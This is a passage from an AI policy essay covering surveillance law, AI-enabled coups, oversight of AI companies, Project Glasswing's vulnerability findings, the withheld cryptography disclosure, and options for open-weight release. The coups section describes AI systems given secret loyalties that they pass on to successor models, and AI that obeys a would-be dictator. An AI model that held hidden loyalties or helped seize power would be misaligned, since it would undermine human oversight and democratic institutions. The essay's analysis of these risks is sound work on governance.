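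Until recently, one practical limit on such purchases was that people had to read the records. Suppose an agency holds 15,000 words of messages, purchases and movements for each of 340 million Americans. An analyst who reads 250 words a minute needs an hour per person, so reading everything once would take 170,000 analysts a full year. The same text is about 20,000 tokens per person, so a model that costs $0.50 per million tokens could read it all for about $3.4 million. The amount of text and the price are hypothetical but plausible.

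A model can also combine records that reveal little separately. If an anonymous phone is at the same address every night and at a union hall every Tuesday evening, its owner can soon be identified. An official could ask for everyone who attended a protest and owes back taxes, and get a list within hours. The list would contain mistakes. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of the U.S. population, 3.4 million people would come under suspicion.

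No federal statute specifically forbids an agency from using a language model to search records it lawfully holds. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the records agencies keep on how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights, but makes an exception for authorised law enforcement. Executive Order 12333 and the Pentagon's own rules limit what intelligence agencies may collect about Americans, though a president can rewrite both. "Mass surveillance" has no single legal definition, so the Pentagon could sincerely call it illegal and still do things Anthropic meant to prohibit.

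Congress has come close to tightening the law. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the bill died in the Senate. Another law, Section 702, lets agencies intercept the communications of foreigners abroad, including their exchanges with Americans. An amendment requiring a warrant to search those communications for Americans' messages failed in the House the same month on a 212 to 212 tie.

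### AI-enabled coups

People who want to seize power have always needed many others to help them. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners ordered an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building, and its members refused. The coup collapsed within days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the people who might refuse.

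They describe three ways this could happen. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey only the leader. Someone could also give AI systems secret loyalties, which those systems might pass on to successors they help build. Finally, a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. The plotters could be a head of state, military officers or the executives of an AI company.

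Current AI systems can't replace an army. Anyone staging a coup has to control buildings and streets, which would take a lot of reliable military robots or enough human accomplices. But a would-be dictator might not need to replace everyone. If AI could run surveillance and keep the ministries working, a general strike by civil servants would be less effective, and fewer soldiers would have to cooperate.

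Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to adopt rules against AI that helps with coups, and to train models to follow them. Auditors would check the models for secret loyalties, and strong security would stop insiders from tampering with them. Davidson and colleagues would also share powerful capabilities among several groups, so that no office or company had exclusive access. For example, an army could buy from competing suppliers so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's AI wouldn't compromise every system.

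These remedies conflict with a demand for full control. A model that refuses to help overthrow the constitution has the kind of built-in restriction that troubled the D.C. Circuit. A coup is illegal, so "all lawful uses" wouldn't cover one, but its leaders would insist that their orders were lawful. Somebody has to decide in advance when a military model may refuse an order, because a model that may never refuse would be less of an obstacle to a coup than the KGB unit was.

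### Safety as a security matter

The policy process can create a milder version of the same problem. RUSI accepts that frontier AI deserves some security attention, but objects to using criteria the public can't see to decide who gets access. Without shared standards, each company negotiates on its own with Washington. RUSI points out that a company the government has just called a supply-chain risk has little leverage to refuse "voluntary" access. Being named a trusted partner may also be worth a lot of money.

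RUSI also fears that attention to spectacular models will leave basic problems unsolved, such as weak logins and staff who fall for phishing emails. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper by Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker for the AI Now Institute, an American research group, similarly argues that policymakers concentrated on hypothetical AI-designed weapons and neglected systems that armies already used for surveillance and choosing targets. Errors in those systems can kill civilians. The systems can also draw on personal data in commercial models, so the paper suggests keeping military AI separate from such models.

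That criticism is fair about 2024, when evidence of danger from AI-designed weapons was thin. It is less persuasive about hacking in 2026, because GLM-5.3 has produced working attacks on current software. Governments can work on both kinds of harm, but officials have limited time, and a security agency will naturally devote most of it to stopping attackers.

The Cato Institute worries more about favouritism. Its analyst Juan Londoño calls Executive Order 14409 a step in the right direction in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models*, but warns that vague criteria for choosing models and partners could allow "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already suing the government when the Commerce Department issued the June directive. Nobody has shown that the lawsuit influenced the directive, but outsiders can't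 rule that out without seeing the government's evidence.

The choice of who runs oversight can make the problem worse. Emil Michael, whose memo called Anthropic a "hostile party", is also building the government's new incident-reporting system for AI companies. He may run it fairly, but Anthropic has reason to be nervous about reporting incidents to him.

Without government oversight, power would still be concentrated in the companies. Anthropic chose who could use Claude Mythos Preview in April, and the people it left out had no right of appeal. Executives could also build secret loyalties into a model, which outside inspection might discover. Some secrecy is useful, since publishing a list of unrepaired security holes would help criminals. State oversight is therefore justified despite these criticisms, but the overseers also need limits.

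### Limits on the overseers

Clear statutory powers would stop officials from using a law written for one purpose to win a different dispute. The European Union, for example, sets out its powers over AI companies in a published law. A broad statute protects much less. The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's designation because the 2018 law refers to "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the court relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words pointed to a narrower threat. Congress could settle the question by adding to the law that an openly stated contract term isn't manipulation.

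Courts can undo a punishment that the evidence doesn't support. Lin blocked the government's actions 17 days after Anthropic sued. But in April the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the parallel designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in an active war. A smaller company might not have survived until the final ruling. Judicial review also offers little protection against secret surveillance. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the government was likely to intercept their messages.

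Published criteria would make favouritism easier to spot, even if officials kept the test questions secret. The criteria wouldn't restrain a president who openly ignored them, but courts and journalists could use them to judge the decision.

Independent evaluators protect against officials who exaggerate a danger or hide one. CAISI can't fully play this role because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the letter against Fable 5. An outside evaluator would need a right to publish its conclusions even when they embarrassed the government, and enough access to reach them. RUSI notes that the EU's code of practice promises evaluators "appropriate access" without defining the term.

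Rules on reusing data would keep safety records from becoming surveillance files. A law could let officials see a customer's conversations to investigate a planned attack, require them to delete the rest, and forbid tax or immigration authorities from searching the conversations. Such protections can fail in a crisis. The Census Bureau had promised confidentiality, but Congress loosened the rules in 1942, and the bureau gave other agencies information that helped them find Japanese Americans. Not collecting data, or deleting it, is therefore safer than relying on legal limits on its use.

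Expiry dates prevent emergency powers from lasting through inertia. The provision that the NSA had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk lapsed in March 2020 when Congress failed to renew it. But Congress has repeatedly renewed Section 702, so an expiry date guarantees little more than a debate. An expiry date would suit a power like the June directive particularly well, because officials would have to persuade somebody else to renew it within a few weeks.

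Whistleblowers are most useful when an abuse is secret and the other safeguards therefore miss it. The public learned about the bulk collection of phone records in 2013 from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, whom the government then charged under the Espionage Act. California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers at AI companies, but not an NSA analyst who sees officials using a model against their opponents. Intelligence staff can legally complain to inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, but President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. An agency that gave most of its analysts' work to AI would also have far fewer people in a position to see an abuse and report it.

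## Arrangements between open release and closed access

Limits on officials make oversight less dangerous, but someone still has to decide who gets a powerful model and when. Developers have options between publishing the weights and keeping nearly everyone out, such as admitting some users before others or delaying a release while defenders prepare. Governments can help by changing the rules or paying for the preparations.

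### Project Glasswing

Trusted access means giving a capable model first, or only, to people and organisations the developer has vetted. Defenders can then use it to repair weaknesses before attackers have a comparable model. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 by giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to Quartz (2026), they included Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and the bank JPMorgan.

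Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. One bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, including power, water and healthcare companies. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that each had to meet security requirements, and that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. By October the project had helped uncover more than 100,000 flaws, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026).

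OpenAI has used similar arrangements. In June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first, the kind of staged launch that Executive Order 14409 envisages. In September it announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that only trusted testers would have access to the model's strongest hacking abilities at first.

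### Finding flaws faster than people can repair them

Partners don't have to publish what they find in their own software, so outsiders can measure only Anthropic's work on open-source projects. Volunteers maintain many of these projects. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in them and rated 6,202 as serious. Specialists checked 1,752 of those rated serious and confirmed that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75 of them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

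In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Mythos did lead two academic benchmarks, but they measure how well a model exploits flaws rather than finds them, and Anthropic had supported their development.

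In November, the security company VulnCheck published a harsher assessment, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, of which 217 were marked as fixed. In two months, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

*Glasswing* (2026), by the German AI news site KIberblick, draws a less dismal result from the same data. It notes that maintainers had published repairs for 629 of the flaws, and that Anthropic had reported only 5,087 to them so far. Maintainers can't be expected to repair flaws they haven't been told about, so 629 out of 5,087, or about 12%, is a fairer rate. It may rise, since many of the reports were probably recent.

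VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. This is weak evidence, because the project aims to repair flaws before anyone uses them. VulnCheck sells data about security flaws and KIberblick runs a small scanning service, so both have a stake in the question.

The quality of the reports is a more serious problem. Anthropic acknowledges in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its staff and contractors had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. It now offers projects free scans, and many maintainers have agreed to receive unreviewed reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor,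 and had yet to assess nine.

AI could also write the repairs, but it isn't very reliable at this yet. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious, complicated flaws. The models often blocked one route of attack and left others open, or changed how the program behaved. Six difficult cases don't show how well AI repairs ordinary bugs. Companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, but they were repairing their own code and had staff who knew it.

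Fixes can also reveal flaws to attackers. GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, even though Mozilla had been using Mythos Preview for months. Finding more flaws therefore helps users only if the fixes reach them quickly.

In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing hadn't yet reduced the risk of cyberattacks enough. The project has clearly helped large companies repair their own software. Its benefit to volunteer-run projects is much less certain, because it increased their workload before it provided more people to help.

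### People without access

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the best tools. Glasswing had about 200 members at the time, at most one in a thousand of those who would need them. Choosing organisations whose failure could affect 100 million people is sensible, but it excludes a town hospital by design. The hospital benefits when Microsoft fixes flaws in Windows, but it still has to find those in its own network.

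People outside the programme also have trouble using the public models for this work. Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its safeguards block most security work. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access with fewer restrictions. This should help small security firms, though an independent researcher without an employer or a reputation may find it harder to qualify.

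Foreign allies have some access through Glasswing, whose new members came from more than 15 countries. But the US order of 12 June cut off even vetted foreign partners from Mythos 5 for two weeks, so allies' access depends on the US government as well as Anthropic. Defenders without access can use an open model, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2.

There was also a dispute over what partners could tell others. Quartz reported that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued in May that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent cyber risks. Otherwise, a bank that learned of a flaw threatening a smaller competitor might have to keep quiet.

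### The cryptography disclosure

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had separately helped them find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They didn't name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses don't affect the American post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027.

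Keeping attacks secret is unusual in cryptography, where researchers normally publish them so that others can check them. People trust an algorithm because many experts have tried in public to break it and failed. People who find ordinary software flaws keep them secret for a while but usually publish within 90 days, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have set no date for publication.

Anthropic had followed the normal practice in July when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for signing messages, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected systems in use, so publishing them was fairly safe.

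*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can test the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version of HAWK and seeing within hours whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is harder to check because it only speeds up an attack that remains impractical. A computer-checked proof helps, but an expert still has to confirm that it proves the right statement.

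Independent cryptographers can't do any of this with the December findings. The Record reported in December 2026 that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which American officials had briefed, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. In principle, the companies could also prove a complete break without revealing their method, by recovering keys that outsiders had chosen. But that would reveal which algorithm was broken, and it wouldn't work for a weakness short of a complete break.

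Secrecy has already caused problems. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) describes a week of online rumours that common encryption had collapsed and that banks were days or weeks from disaster. Engineers who can replace only some systems this year also don't know which to replace first. The NSA, whose work includes breaking foreign codes, learned of the weaknesses before most of the people they affect, though nobody has shown that it used them.

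Withholding the methods still seems right for now. A company can fix a browser flaw and send out the update within days, but replacing an encryption algorithm means changing phones, bank cards and industrial equipment worldwide. Naming the algorithm could also show a rival with a strong model where to look.

The secret may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months of each other, so a third could do the same. The two companies are also strengthening safeguards that stop their models from helping to attack widely used cryptography. That will hinder honest cryptographers who want to find the weaknesses, but it won't affect a foreign government with its own model. A promise to publish by a particular date, perhaps soon after the companies finish moving their own systems, would preserve most of the protection that secrecy provides and let scientists plan to check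 the work.

### Tiered release

Trusted access usually leaves the weights with the developer. *Beyond the Binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes a system that also sets rules for who may download them. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a model exceeded agreed safety limits but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download the weights. Biomedical databases such as the UK Biobank already give approved researchers similar access to sensitive data.

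Outside researchers could work with a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can run experiments but can't copy the weights. Leaks are less likely than if researchers could download the weights, but the sandbox's operator can see their research and decide which experiments to allow. *Beyond the Binary* accepts that some future models might be too dangerous for any level of openness, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

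Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the American developer hopes to widen access to a model in stages. The model would go first to a limited group of users and then to the public under monitoring. The company could also let people fine-tune the model on its servers, a service it sells, before publishing the weights. Hosted fine-tuning gives customers much of the control they want, while the company can still watch for misuse and revoke access.

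The company published the weights of its Inkling models after testing them internally and having four outside organisations test them. It also trained versions that no longer refused harmful requests, to see what an attacker could get out of them. These versions were no more dangerous in biology or hacking than existing open models, so the company judged that release would add little risk. That reasoning is sound for a single release, but each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of them can still add up to a lot of danger.

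Thinking Machines acknowledges that it hasn't yet decided what evidence should justify moving a model from one stage to the next. Without such a standard, a developer could call almost any release schedule "staged". *Beyond the Binary* recommends that the AI safety institutes develop common thresholds and tests, because one company can now publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

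### The adaptation buffer

A delay is useful only if people act during it. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its spread to models that anyone can get. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

Toner prefers a temporary delay because the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. She imagines a world in which nuclear weapons need less uranium each year. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large garden, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed AI ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, face this problem, but controls on the most advanced AI don't, since training the best model keeps getting more expensive.

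AISI's estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months at hacking can be used to work out a timeline. Suppose a closed model with a new hacking ability reaches trusted defenders on 7 April, and software maintainers need 90 days to repair each flaw after hearing about it.

| | Four-month gap | Seven-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders get the closed model | 7 April | 7 April |
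| Last day to report a flaw and still have 90 days to repair it | 9 May | 9 August |
| An open model has the same ability | 7 August | 7 November |
| Time available for finding flaws | About 1 month | About 4 months |

Three more months of delay give defenders four times as long to look for flaws, but faster repairs help almost as much. If maintainers needed two weeks instead of 90 days to repair flaws, defenders would have about three and a half months to search even with the shorter delay. Users would still need time to install the repairs, so the actual search times would be shorter.

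The example starts on the day Glasswing began, and actual events were close to the four-month case. Four months later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which could build complete attacks much as Mythos Preview had. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, but at least one company had one sooner.

The buffer didn't end for every kind of attack at once. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, well above the 54.4% that Z.ai announced for GLM-5.3. Defenders therefore still had some time to prepare for the hardest attacks on browsers. In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to strengthen their defences (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

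Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open versions of new capabilities, and researchers can get better at predicting dangerous abilities, so that preparations start before the first model has them. She doesn't claim that this will always be enough. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. She also limits the argument to misuse by people. If the danger is that an AI system escapes human control, it begins with the first capable model, so the time open models take to catch up is irrelevant.

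### The European exemption for open-source models

To protect openness, the EU AI Act gives open-source developers fewer duties. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models. An open-source developer is exempt from both duties if its licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and if it publishes the weights, a description of the architecture and information on how to use the model. It must still have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of its training data.

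The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 interpret the open-source exemption narrowly. A model doesn't qualify if its licence forbids commercial use or if the developer charges for access to it. Many models that anyone can download therefore don't qualify.

The exemption doesn't cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the Act's threshold for systemic risk. Their developers have the full set of duties even if they publish the weights. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. This power could matter for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which may fall just below the threshold.

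*Beyond the Binary* warns of a two-tier system in which regulators examine closed models rigorously but give similar open ones little scrutiny. The systemic risk rule should prevent this for the largest models, provided the Commission uses its power over models just below the threshold. For smaller models, the exemption saves developers some paperwork but leaves the businesses that use their models with less information.

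Under the guidelines, people who fine-tune open models also get some protection. They generally take on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. A hospital adapting a model to its own records would use far less.

### A safe harbour in exchange for open weights

A legal safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. American AI companies want one from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. If three developers agreed to delay their next models by two months for safety tests, the delay could protect the public, or it could let all three avoid the cost of competing. A company that misjudges how a court will see the agreement may have to pay three times the damage it caused.

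In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety, but only models they had already released. Lawfare suggests they may have worried that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate security work.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Others doubt that companies need one. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asks contributors whether existing law can already distinguish real safety cooperation from a cartel. If it can, clearer guidance from the authorities would be enough, and Congress wouldn't have to give up any power to punish collusion.

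In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposed antitrust protection for developers that publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. The protection would let them cooperate with competitors on safety and on preventing theft and distillation.

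The regular schedule matters because businesses hesitate to build on American open models when they don't know whether another will follow. The leading American companies don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. If they published them, hosting companies could compete to offer them cheaply, as they now do with Chinese models.

The schedule and the evaluation can conflict. Suppose a developer has promised to publish a model every year and this year's model fails its evaluation. If the developer loses its protection, it has a strong reason to look for a lenient evaluator, but if it keeps its protection, it could satisfy the bargain for years without publishing anything. Congress could deal with this by requiring the developer to publish an older or weaker model instead.

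The companies would lose some revenue to free versions of their own models, which might also draw customers away from smaller American developers of open models. The public would gain more choice but also bear the risk that the companies use their safety talks to discuss prices or release dates. A narrow law could limit that risk by listing the permitted subjects and requiring the companies to keep records of their meetings.

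### Public computing power and resilience

Governments can also make open models more useful by paying for the computers researchers need. A university can download Kimi K3.1 Pro for free but may not have the hardware to run it. The US National Science Foundation started a pilot of a National AI Research Resource in January 2024 to give researchers access to computing power, data and models. California's SB 53 includes plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

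Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. Running at 40% of full speed, they would take about three weeks to perform as many operations as DeepSeek used to train R1. But many projects share the machine, so it is better suited to studying models than to competing with the leading developers. About twenty of its chips would be enough to run Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and scientists could look for backdoors or test safeguards without the company's permission.

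A public cluster needs its own rules, because someone could use it to make a model more dangerous. The operator can check who its users are and what they propose to do, as it would for any scarce scientific equipment. Researchers who can't get approval are no worse off than they were before the cluster existed.

Spending on resilience prepares society for models that are already out of anyone's control. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) recommends this preparation alongside efforts to change what AI systems can do. Besides DNA screening and stockpiles of protective equipment, Toner suggests developing antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. To protect against hacking, governments could help water and power operators improve their security.

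Repairing open-source software would be a relatively cheap place to start. Suppose, for illustration, that a skilled programmer needed three days to check and deal with each of Anthropic's 5,087 reports. That would take about 15,000 days, or a year's work for about 70 people. At $200,000 per person, it would cost $14 million. Finding 70 people who know the relevant code would be harder than finding the money, so governments might do better to pay existing maintainers, many of whom are unpaid.

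Companies have begun to pay for some of this. Anthropic now sends engineers and its strongest models to some of the people who protect power grids and water systems. But a company can choose whom to help and when to stop, and it won't necessarily choose the places with the least money. Hedlin also wants the US government to make developing safer open-weight models a national priority, so that people have an alternative to Chinese ones. That would give honest users a better choice, though criminals could keep using whichever model suited them.

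The table compares the arrangements.

| Arrangement | Which danger it reduces | What it costs openness | Does it work on models released abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted access | Attacks on software that selected defenders repair | Most people wait, and outsiders can't check all the results | Partly, because repairs protect against attackers using any model |
| Telling the government first and withholding methods | Use of a new weakness before people can replace the affected systems | Scientists can't check or build on the finding | No, if a foreign model finds the same weakness |
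| Tiered or delayed release | Misuse of the most capable models while defenders prepare | Later access to weights, or none for some people | Only if foreign developers do the same |
| EU open-source exemption | None directly, but it keeps rules from burdening small developers | Nothing for models that qualify | Yes, if the developer offers the model in the EU |
| Antitrust safe harbour | Theft, distillation and dependence on Chinese models | Nothing, since it would add open releases | No, but it would provide alternatives |
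| Public computing power | Concentration of research in a few companies | Nothing | Yes, researchers can study any open model |
| Resilience funding | Damage from attacks, whichever model the attacker uses | Nothing | Yes |
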